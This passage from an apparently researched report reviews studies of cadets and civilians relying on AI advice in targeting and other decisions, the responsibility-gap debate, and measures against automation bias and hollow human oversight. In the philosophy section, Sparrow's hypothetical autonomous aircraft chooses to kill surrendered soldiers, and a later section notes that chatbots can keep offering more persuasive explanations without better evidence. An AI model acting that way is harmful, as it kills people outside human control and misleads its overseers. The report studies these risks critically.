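In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) used both measures with 31 third- or fourth-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators and looked at a grid showing groups of ten allied soldiers and, on most trials, one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. If they attacked, they might kill 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies, with a probability between 10% and 50% depending on the distance. An attack that puts 20 allies at a 20% risk would kill four on average, which is better than losing five. With 30 allies at the same risk, it would kill six on average, so it is better to hold fire.

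In one block of trials, the cadets had only a display that marked the danger zone. In another they also had a gauge showing the expected losses, and in a third the software recommended whether to attack. The cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the gauge and 59 with the recommendation. But their estimates of the delay did not change with the level of help.

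The direct question and the time estimates may measure different things. A cadet can feel fully in control of a key press and still think the software shares responsibility for the decision. Thirty-one people may also have been too few to reveal a small change in the estimates.

Feeling less responsible didn't make the cadets' decisions worse. They attacked in 54% of the difficult trials, and this share did not clearly depend on how much help they had. That is about the right rate, because attacking was the better choice in seven of the 15 combinations of allies and risk, holding fire was better in seven, and one was a tie. Across all trials, the cadets chose the option with the lower expected losses 95.8% of the time with the recommendation, 92.6% with the gauge and 94.1% with the basic display. But the software never recommended the worse option, so the experiment can't show whether cadets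 who felt less responsible would have been slower to catch a mistake.

Time pressure also seems to reduce felt responsibility slightly. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the same academy but did not report the two groups separately. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide on a strike that might harm civilians, allies or infrastructure. They rated their responsibility at 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15, and at 69 with AI advice and 75 without it.

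These differences are small on a 200-point scale. The researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI's advice, but they report only how often participants attacked, not how often participants followed the advice. Only the type of situation clearly affected how often they attacked. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before rating their responsibility for it, so luck may have influenced the ratings.

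Advice can also change what cadets think is right. Tossell and colleagues had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a human adviser or a robot with a humanlike face. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. When the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot and 10 of the 21 with the human changed their answers. The same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again.

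The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, but both gave their advice in writing, so the cadets may have been responding to the words and not to who gave them. The experiment also had no group without advice, and some people might have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Still, cadets who change their answer twice in a few minutes may find it hard to say afterwards how much of the decision was their own.

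### Orders, subordinates and robots

Soldiers also take orders, and orders affect the sense of agency even when no machine is involved. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent who delivered painful electric shocks, and a victim. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they made someone else deliver the shock, so two people can cause harm together without either fully feeling that they did it.

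The effect of orders may depend on military experience. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, gave a similar task to civilian students, junior cadets, senior cadets and privates. Orders weakened the civilians' sense of agency but made no difference to the junior cadets or the privates. The junior cadets' sense of agency was already lower than the civilians' when they chose freely, so they weren't resisting the effect of orders. The senior cadets were more like the civilians, with a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely. Officer training may explain this. Selection doesn't seem to, because junior cadets who stayed in the military had a lower sense of agency than those who left. Results from cadets may therefore not apply to the privates who will work beside many of these machines.

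A machine that only carries out orders seems to have the opposite effect from one that gives advice. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) paid 48 volunteers small sums for ordering real shocks to another participant. On average, volunteers felt 86% responsible when a simple robot pressed the button for them, 76% when a human did, and 56% when they only passed on the experimenter's order to a human. They ordered about the same number of shocks through the robot as through the human, and their estimates of the delay did not differ.

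The likely explanation is that volunteers could share responsibility with a human who agreed to press the button, but not with a device that carried out a command. If so, a commander who replaces soldiers with remote-controlled robots might feel more responsible for the harm the robots do, while one who replaces an intelligence officer with targeting software might not. The robot in this experiment made no choices, so the result is weak evidence of how people would feel about a robot that selects its own targets.

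This evidence also raises doubts about a proposal in *Who is controlling whom?*, a paper on AI in security. The paper warns that humans who keep the power to decide may become "moral scapegoats" for an AI system's mistakes. It considers the reverse arrangement, in which AI directs and a human carries out the action, and suggests that this would tie the moral act more closely to a moral agent. But in Caspar and colleagues' experiments, people who carried out or passed on somebody else's decision often felt less agency or responsibility. If software has the same effect as a human commander, people who carry out an AI system's decisions would often feel less responsible for them too.

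### Does fear of blame change what people do?

An operator who expects blame could follow the machine's recommendation, so they can say they did as it advised, or reject the recommendation, to avoid answering for a decision they don't understand. Which choice is safer for the operator depends on how other people would judge each mistake. In the crash study, participants gave a human about 82 points of blame for wrongly overriding the machine and 68 for wrongly leaving it alone.

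Suppose an operator disagrees with a machine, thinks the machine has probability *r* of being right, and cares only about avoiding blame. The expected blame is (1 − *r*) × 68 points for following the machine and *r* × 82 for overriding it. Following therefore brings less blame whenever *r* is above 68/150, or about 45%. An operator who wanted only to be correct would follow the machine when *r* was above 50%, so these ratings would make people slightly more inclined to defer to it.

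Targeting could reverse this, because people are more likely to discover wrong strikes than wrong rejections. A wrong strike leaves bodies, but if an officer rejects a real target, possibly no one will ever learn of the mistake. If every wrong strike came to light but only a quarter of wrong rejections did, the expected blame for rejecting good advice would fall to *r* × 20.5. The officer would then need to be about 77% sure that the software was right before approving the strike. The same fear of blame could therefore make a person seem deferential to algorithms in a car but averse to them in a targeting cell.

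This is only a calculation, and the question seems to be untested among soldiers. The Israeli personnel who approved fewer strikes on software's advice were most reluctant when many civilians were at risk. Fear of blame would predict this, but an officer with no such fear should also demand better evidence before a strike like that. One of the Japanese respondents said they would refuse to let the ambulance drive itself if its driver might have to answer for an accident, but they might act differently in practice.

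In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants in a money game decided how much to give another person and could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it. This fits the idea that people use machines to offload blame, but some may have called the AI responsible afterwards to excuse a choice they had already made.

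A better test would give soldiers a task in which they could check the machine's advice. Researchers would tell the soldiers what they must answer for: following wrong advice in one group, rejecting right advice in a second, and both in a third. If fear of blame matters, the first group should follow the machine least and the second most.

### The responsibility gap

Experiments can show whom people blame, but not whom they ought to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" in an argument about machines that learn. He starts from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. The machine itself isn't a suitable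 target for blame either, so it can cause harm for which no one is responsible.

Robert Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew what it was doing and had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

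1. People can fight a war justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. A truly autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers and its commander can't fully predict or control.
3. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for those choices, especially if they had warned the army about this risk.
4. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible, because the commander's orders did not determine what the machine chose.
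5. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible for the deaths, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premise about the commander is the easiest to dispute. Suppose tests show that a weapon misidentifies one target in 200, and a commander uses it against 1,000 targets. The commander can't know which targets it will get wrong, but should expect about five mistakes. Being unable to predict a particular death doesn't excuse someone who knowingly accepted the risk of several. People already reason this way about artillery, where no gunner can predict exactly where each shell will land.

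Sparrow could answer that this treats the weapon as an unreliable tool, whereas his aircraft decides for itself. That is fair, but it limits his argument to machines that decide for themselves. With a program like Lavender, people set the cutoff and the amount of checking, so there are human decisions to examine even when an individual reviewer has little control.

### Can someone else answer for the machine?

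Many military writers would hold commanders responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by a US defence studies centre, calls for armies to reassert "the inalienable responsibilities of human command". It opposes both banning military AI and developing ethical frameworks for machines. Holding commanders responsible is a good rule when the commander chose to deploy the weapon, knew its limits and could have refused. The rule is weaker when the commander received false test results, because calling the responsibility inalienable would assign blame without making it deserved.

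Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Designers, testers, procurement officials, commanders and operators each control part of what happens, and the harm may result from their combined decisions. The Patriot shootdowns fit this well, since investigators found faults in the software's criteria, the communications and the training. But sharing doesn't always close the responsibility gap. If five people each made a small, excusable error and the combination killed someone, their combined fault may not match the harm. Sharing also makes it easy for each person to blame the others.

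An army could avoid this by having one officer accept responsibility in advance, much as a ship's captain answers for what the crew does. The officer would sign for the machine before a mission and answer for the result, even without having done anything wrong. The Japanese ambulance staff seem to think about their own work similarly. The arrangement is fair only if the officer has the information to judge the machine and the authority to leave it behind. An officer without both would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent.

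The reply that machines are no worse than human subordinates is partly right. Human soldiers are unpredictable too, and a commander can train them well, give lawful orders and still find that one of them has shot a prisoner. In that case, however, the soldier is responsible. If Sparrow's aircraft does the same thing, there is no soldier to try. (Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can act independently without being fully responsible for what they do. The comparison may also count against him, because people usually blame the adults who sent the children to fight.)

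Machines and humans are much more alike when they make honest mistakes. A tired, well-trained soldier can misread a screen and kill someone without deserving serious blame. The inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown recommended no discipline for anyone. Whether or not that was the right decision, armed forces can clearly cause deaths for which they punish nobody even without autonomous weapons. Sparrow's argument is therefore a reason to avoid machines that could choose to kill prisoners. It is less persuasive against machines that fail by misidentifying targets, provided that someone has carefully tested them and decided where to use them.

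### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

People disagree partly because they use "responsible" to mean different things. To blame someone is to say that they did wrong and had no good excuse. Liability is a legal burden, such as a duty to pay compensation or accept a punishment. Criminal liability usually requires some fault, but a law can make a manufacturer or a state pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. A duty to explain requires someone to say what happened, why, and what will change.

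Suppose a software update causes a drone to misidentify farm trucks as military trucks. The crew follows its procedure, fires at a truck and kills a farmer. The crew may deserve no blame, while an official who skipped the tests of the update deserves a good deal of it. The state could owe the farmer's family compensation either way. The commander should explain why the procedure allowed the strike, and the manufacturer should explain what the update changed.

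Suppose the official did test the update thoroughly, and the fault appeared only under a rare combination of dust and evening light. There may be nobody left to blame, but the family should still receive compensation, and the commander and the manufacturer still have to explain what happened. The responsibility-gap argument is mainly about blame and punishment, and it doesn't show that these other duties disappear.

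The duty to explain is also the hardest to fulfil when the machine is complicated. A court can order a payment without knowing why the software mistook the truck for a military one, but the commander can explain the strike only with a record of what the software displayed, what the crew opened and how long they looked at it.

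## Which measures have improved reliance when tested?

To prevent bad strikes, designers and trainers can change what a crew sees, what it practises and when it receives the machine's advice. The most encouraging results come from telling people promptly whether the machine was right, and from displays that show its plans with their expected outcomes. Having people give their own answer before they see the machine's advice reduces overtrust in some tasks. Explanations and confidence scores often reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. Almost all of this evidence comes from civilians in simulations, so it is a rough guide to what would work for soldiers.

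Judging any of these measures requires both the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. A measure that makes people more sceptical of all advice raises the second share and lowers the first. Overall accuracy can hide this trade-off. If a machine is right 75% of the time, accepting one percentage point more of its right advice adds three times as much to accuracy as rejecting one point more of its wrong advice. If it is right 95% of the time, it adds 19 times as much. Accuracy can therefore rise while people catch fewer errors, as happened with the richest display in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

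### Showing what the machine is doing

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the best-known approach to transparency, a US Army model with three levels. At level 1, the machine shows its current state, goals and plans. At level 2, it shows its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. At level 3, it shows the expected outcome, the chance of success and any uncertainty about either. A supply robot might show that it is heading for the rally point (level 1), that it is taking the long way round to save battery (level 2), and that it should arrive in 12 minutes unless the bridge is blocked (level 3). A soldier who knows the bridge is down can step in before the robot reaches it.

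*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes tests of the model in three military simulations. In one, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. When the display included the robot's projections, participants understood its reasoning and predicted its next state better. They also trusted it more and reported no extra workload. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. This is evidence of better understanding, but it doesn't show whether participants relied on the robot more appropriately.

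The tests with several vehicles come closer to measuring reliance. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in a base-defence mission, and a software planner suggested which vehicles and routes to use. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the planner's reasoning, and the third also added projections and uncertainty. With the fullest display, students were best at both accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, and they took no longer to decide. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with uncertainty as a separate step. Students again performed best with the fullest display, but they took longer.

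A larger experiment also supports transparency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. They weighed travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. A software adviser recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. The display always showed how the adviser had weighed these factors, and for half of the missions it also showed the calculations and the projected effects of conditions such as rain. Students used the advice more accurately with the fuller display and decided faster, with less effort.

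Transparency seems to correct undertrust more reliably than overtrust. In two earlier experiments with similar tasks, Tatasciore and colleagues found that transparency helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice, and that it made them more inclined to agree with the machine in general. Bhaskara and colleagues found that a more transparent display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

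Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the automation was before each block of missions. A transparent display helped participants reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but it didn't correct their overreliance when reliability was high, possibly because people don't read the display closely when they expect the advice to be right. A crew with a very good targeting system might therefore get the least protection from a display of its reasoning.

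More detail can also do harm. In the third simulation, software called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. Some of its messages gave no reason, some gave one ("Dense Fog ahead"), and some also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"). Giving the reason made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. Adding the age of the report brought complacency back to about its level when no reason was given. Participants may not have known what to make of the age, even though it matters to a convoy commander because the fog may have lifted since the report. An ambiguous detail can make a message look more thorough without helping anyone check it.

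In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes, and giving reasons made less difference than in the first. The results depended more on how prone people said they were to complacency. The extra information may have helped careful people judge the routes for themselves, while less careful people may have just accepted it.

A visible mistake may also affect trust more than a good display does. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how transparency works when a robot is unreliable. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that people's confidence in the robot fell after it made a mistake, even when it had shown its reasoning. This doesn't necessarily mean that transparency failed. As with apologies, restoring trust completely would be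 the wrong goal, and a rating of general confidence doesn't show whether people lost trust in the robot only under the conditions that caused the mistake.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Explaining the reasons for a particular recommendation can reduce both overtrust and undertrust if the explanation gives people something they can check. Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill (2016) tested automatically generated explanations in an online simulation, in which a reconnaissance robot searched buildings and advised a human teammate whether to wear protective gear inside. The explanations improved both trust and the team's performance. The rise in performance is better evidence of improved reliance than the rise in trust, since an explanation can also raise trust in an unreliable robot.

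Later research is less encouraging. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, published between 2015 and April 2025. They conclude that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but are often not enough to improve their decisions. In one of these experiments, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps showing which areas had led to the software's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. But the overall differences between groups were not significant, so this experiment is weak evidence by itself.

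Other experiments in the review had similar results. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the software was wrong. In a study of hiring decisions with 1,403 people, complicated explanations added to the mental effort of the task. Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 people who screened chemotherapy prescriptions four kinds of explanation, and none made them much better at spotting wrong advice.

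In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to use and the task was hard, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. For example, it takes a minute to solve a difficult maze but only seconds to see that a proposed path runs through a wall.

In targeting, this would favour explanations that point to evidence over those that only sound reasonable. For example, an officer can check a dated photograph of the vehicle beside one of a farm truck, but has nothing to check if told only that "the vehicle matches a known hostile pattern". More detail also made the Israeli personnel more willing to accept software's recommendations, though not necessarily better at picking out the bad ones.

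Chatbots make the problem harder because an officer who questions a recommendation may keep getting more persuasive explanations without any better evidence. Current models are much better than GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues tested, so their wrong advice may be rarer, but it could also be more convincing.

### Confidence scores, right and wrong

A machine can also display an estimate of how likely its advice is to be right. In principle, this gives people what they need to calibrate their trust, but it helps only if they know what to do when the estimate is low.

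In an invented example, a machine recommends one of two options and labels half of its advice "high confidence" and half "low confidence". The high-confidence advice is right 85% of the time and the low-confidence advice 65%. The table shows how often two operators would be right with this advice, if one is right 70% of the time without help and the other 55%.

| What the operator does | Operator who is right 70% of the time alone | Operator who is right 55% of the time alone |
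|---|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 75% | 75% |
| Follows high-confidence advice and otherwise uses own judgement | 77.5% | 70% |
| Follows high-confidence advice and does the opposite of the rest | 60% | 60% |

The labels help the better operator a little. They hurt the weaker one, who should follow even the low-confidence advice because it is still better than guessing. (The example assumes that operators do equally well on both halves. In reality, cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too, which would make the labels less useful.)

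McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a decision aid for dealing with aircraft icing. Pilots who saw how the aid's confidence changed from case to case were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right, a mistake similar to the one in the bottom row.

The experiment with 131 students found a similar trade-off. About half of them also saw a label describing the adviser as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the adviser was somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice, and they decided more slowly and found the task harder. Overall, students with the labels did no better than students without them. The labels didn't work better with the transparent display either, although one might expect a warning of low confidence to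 prompt people to check the machine's reasoning.

Other results vary with the task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. A graded estimate of the machine's certainty didn't help, whether it was a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. Graded alarms, which add a level such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high", have done better than two-level alarms, possibly because a middle level clearly suggests taking a closer look.

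All this assumes that the displayed confidence is roughly accurate. Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested confidence scores that were often inaccurate in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. Fourteen military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with almost no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed a score from 0 to 100% for each possible target, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. Across four missions, the experimenters made the score inaccurate for 11 of the 20 possible targets. Participants could check the score by opening the readings from the individual aircraft.

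Participants also rated their trust on the tablet throughout each mission. Scielzo and Lin conclude that these ratings are a good indicator of trust. A display might one day use them to adapt to a pilot who trusts it too much. Every participant saw a score, so the experiment can't show whether a score is better than none. After each attack or classification, participants learned whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to notice that the scores were unreliable.

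False information about reliability can do the most harm to people who pay attention to it, as the West Point cadets did when they gave more weight to a supposedly well-tested adviser.

A confidence score usually comes from the same software as the advice, so one fault can corrupt both. A detector that has only worked in open ground may mistake scrap metal for a mine and give that answer a score of 95%. Units should therefore compare the scores with actual results in the conditions where they will use the machine. If advice with a score of 90% is right only 60% of the time in rubble, it would be safer to hide the score there.

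### Training people for a fallible teammate

Training can teach people about the machine, the task or teamwork. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared these approaches more directly than most studies. Thirty teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had two civilians, a navigator and a photographer. A researcher in another room played their pilot from a script, but the civilians believed the pilot was a computer program.

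Every team had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. There were three versions of this training, with ten teams in each. The control version taught the basic task. In coordination training, the pilot passed on and asked for important information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to set an example of good communication. In calibration training, the slides warned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the team to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

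The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. In three of them, the pilot failed, for instance by not understanding a message or by using the wrong speed and altitude. In the last and most serious case, a simulated cyberattack sent the drone toward an enemy position while the pilot reported that it was on course.

Coordination training worked best. Teams that received it overcame the pilot's own failures more often than control teams did. They also shared information more readily and photographed targets more efficiently. The researchers had expected the training to help with equipment faults, such as a blank screen, but found no benefit there. Each team faced three pilot failures, so each group had only about 30 chances to overcome one, and the result for those failures needs repeating.

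Calibration training affected reported trust more than performance. After the fifth mission, the trained teams agreed more strongly than the other teams that they had trusted the pilot, apparently because its failures surprised them less. But they were no better than the control teams at overcoming those failures, and scores on a longer trust questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

It is also unclear whether their trust was better calibrated, as the name of the training suggests, because the experiment had no standard for how much trust the pilot deserved. Trust that holds steady through several failures could be realistic, or people may have learned to excuse the failures. The teams had nobody else to fly the drone, so they could only keep working with the pilot or give up. Calibrated trust is most useful when people have a choice, such as whether to check a recommendation or ignore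 it.

The West Point comparison can't settle whether education works, because the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. Cadets knew far more about AI than the civilians did, and 33 of the 236 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. But in Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, people with more background in AI were not clearly less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against the simplest explanation, that general knowledge of AI protected the cadets. West Point could test its teaching by randomly choosing which cadets take a course on AI first and giving everyone the aircraft task before the other cadets take the course.

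More specific training looks more promising. In the NASA experiment with students who flew alone or in pairs, training that explained both kinds of automation error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. In a hiring exercise with 93 people, Kupfer and colleagues found that participants checked an AI system's recommendations more carefully after a warning that it could be wrong. Emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on checking, which is a small reason to doubt that making officers more answerable would by itself make them more careful.

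Knowledge of the task may protect people better than knowledge of AI. Dikmen and Burns gave some of the 40 students in a loan-assessment experiment extra information about lending, and these students relied less on the AI system when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study also resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices. Someone who couldn't do the job without the machine will struggle to notice its mistakes, however much they know about automation bias. Even training and expertise together don't protect people completely, since planted errors still seem to have misled some of the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan.

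### Answering first and slowing down

People who see the machine's answer first tend to look for evidence that supports it, an effect called anchoring. Making them commit to their own answer beforehand should reduce this effect. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with 199 people who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Others saw it immediately, with either a simple explanation or a statement of uncertainty.

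People relied less on wrong suggestions with the three restrictions than with the simpler displays. When the suggestion was right, both approaches worked about equally well, so the restrictions seem to have reduced overtrust without causing undertrust. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking. But people liked the restrictions less, and they tended to perform worse with the designs they rated most highly. An army that chose its software by operators' preferences could therefore pick the wrong version.

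Results from studies of doctors are more mixed. Cabitza and colleagues worked with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists to compare seeing the software's answer before and after giving their own. Seeing it first improved accuracy overall but made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who answered first sometimes kept their own wrong answers when the software disagreed, and sometimes later trusted it too much after it had agreed with them. If the software is better than the doctor, withholding its answer until the doctor has answered can therefore lead to fewer correct diagnoses overall.

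Answering before the robot isn't enough when people have no way to check. In the simulated drone strike, the civilian participants answered first and still deferred to the robot most of the time when it disagreed. An initial answer is most useful when it comes with a reason the person can return to, such as "I marked this truck as civilian because it is carrying hay."

Extra time can help too. Cao and colleagues limited how long 40 people could look at a problem before seeing the machine's answer, and how long they had to decide afterwards. The machine's answer influenced people more when they had little time to decide, and a longer first look made them trust their own judgement more. People resisted the machine's influence better in a spatial reasoning task than when estimating how many objects they saw, perhaps because they could work through the spatial task step by step.

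Thirty extra seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations would take a busy targeting cell more than eight hours. A delay also helps only if people have something to do during it, and the students in Jones and colleagues' study left most of their time unused.

### Letting people see the machine fail

People who have only seen a machine succeed may not know what its failures look like. Trainers can include failures in practice, but the order matters. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 people, those who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, who underestimated what it could do. Explanations didn't correct either impression. Showing failures early therefore seems to reduce overtrust partly by causing undertrust, which does more harm than good if the machine is usually better than its operator.

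Trainers can reduce this problem by planting failures where the real machine would fail. The soldier in the first example is right 70% of the time, while the detector is right 85% of the time in open ground and 60% in rubble. Suppose practice includes 100 objects and 25 failures. If trainers plant failures at the same rate in both kinds of terrain, the soldier learns that the detector is right 75% of the time everywhere. The soldier would then sensibly follow it everywhere and get 75 out of 100 objects right in the field. If trainers instead put 9 of the 25 failures in open ground and 16 in rubble, to match the real detector, the soldier can learn to follow it only in open ground and get 79 right.

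This requires trainers to know where the machine fails, which is often the hardest part. If an army hasn't tested a detector in rubble, its trainers can't simulate realistic failures there, and its soldiers may trust the detector too much.

Telling people whether each piece of advice was right has a similar purpose, but it also shows them the machine's successes. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who got this feedback learned to side with a good chatbot and resist a bad one. Few other measures have improved reliance as clearly in both directions. The task was easier than real life, though, because a machine that is always right or always wrong is much simpler to learn about than one that fails mainly in certain conditions, such as dust or fading light.

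Romeo and Conti report a study by Tatasciore and Loft (2025) in which 160 students received feedback designed to calibrate their trust in a transparent adviser for unmanned vehicles. The feedback didn't help them recognise wrong advice. Feedback probably works best when it shows people which cases the machine gets wrong, not just whether they trust it too much overall. People rarely get that information quickly in combat, so practice with known answers may be the only chance to give it to them.

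The table compares the measures. "Moderate" means that several experiments are relevant to the question or that one gave a large, clear result. The participants in these experiments were almost always civilians.

| Measure | Effect on overtrust | Effect on undertrust | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing plans, reasoning and expected results | Mixed | Usually reduces it | Usually none, though decisions took longer in one test | Moderate |
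| Explaining recommendations | Often increases it, but may reduce it if the explanation is easy to check | May reduce it | Reading time | Moderate, with conflicting results |
| Showing confidence | Reduces it when the score is low, and can increase it when the score is wrong | Increases it when the score is low | Slower decisions when the score is low | Moderate, with conflicting results |
| Training about machine errors | Reduced it in the NASA experiment | Unclear | Practice time only | Weak |
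| Answering first or waiting | Reduces it if people can check the evidence | No clear change in one experiment, but some doctors clung to their own mistakes | Extra time on every decision | Moderate |
| Seeing failures early | Reduces it | Can increase it | Practice time only | Weak |
| Prompt feedback on whether advice was right | Reduces it | Reduces it | Little, if someone knows the right answer | Moderate for chatbots, weak for military machines |

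## How should oversight of human-machine teams be designed in high-stakes work?

Requiring a person to approve a machine's recommendations does not by itself make a team safe, and in many experiments it led to worse decisions than the machine made alone. Approval is more likely to help when the person has time to check, evidence that doesn't come from the machine, and the authority to reject its recommendations. Current rules call for human judgment but contain little about these conditions, and the main American directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover targeting software that only makes recommendations. Researchers have tested some of the measures that would make approval more than a formality, but hardly ever on soldiers.

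### The trouble with adding an approver

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents on software that helps governments make decisions, such as whom to release before trial. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

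Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve everything the software produces. Discretion does little good if people use it badly. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode software's advice and detained people it had recommended releasing. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how one weighs detention against the risk of a crime. But judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, which is much harder to defend.

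The documents that call for "meaningful" involvement don't define the term. They suggest that officials should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider other information. Green replies that judges can already disagree with such software, and that this hasn't led to better decisions.

Green also thinks these policies do harm, because a human approver makes a poor algorithm look acceptable. When the algorithm fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the approver, who becomes a moral crumple zone. Green would instead make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review and approve the justification.

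The demand for evidence seems right, and armies could adopt it easily. Requiring public approval is harder, because a published account of where a targeting system fails would help an enemy deceive it. A legislative committee with access to secret material might be a reasonable substitute.

Green's suggestion that people can't oversee algorithms at all is less convincing. He mentions one exception himself, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their software's errors. The West Point cadets and the most experienced radiologists also resisted wrong advice better than less skilled people did. Oversight evidently works for some people under some conditions, so an agency should have to show that its own staff meet those conditions.

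Writing about military AI, Kahn (2025) similarly argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the workload of someone already under stress. For example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch and remain responsible.

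The example shows that more human control isn't always safer. But a catapult launch is the same brief task every time, and the Navy has had decades to test the computer. A targeting system may encounter a new kind of vehicle or camouflage every week, so its past record is a weaker reason to let it operate without human intervention.

### When a pair does worse than the machine

The best summary of how well people and AI work together is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary.

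| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about accuracy would on average have done better using the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a targeting officer does. In tasks such as writing or drawing, pairs seemed to do slightly better than either alone, though this could be due to chance.

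A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They cite one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. People were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

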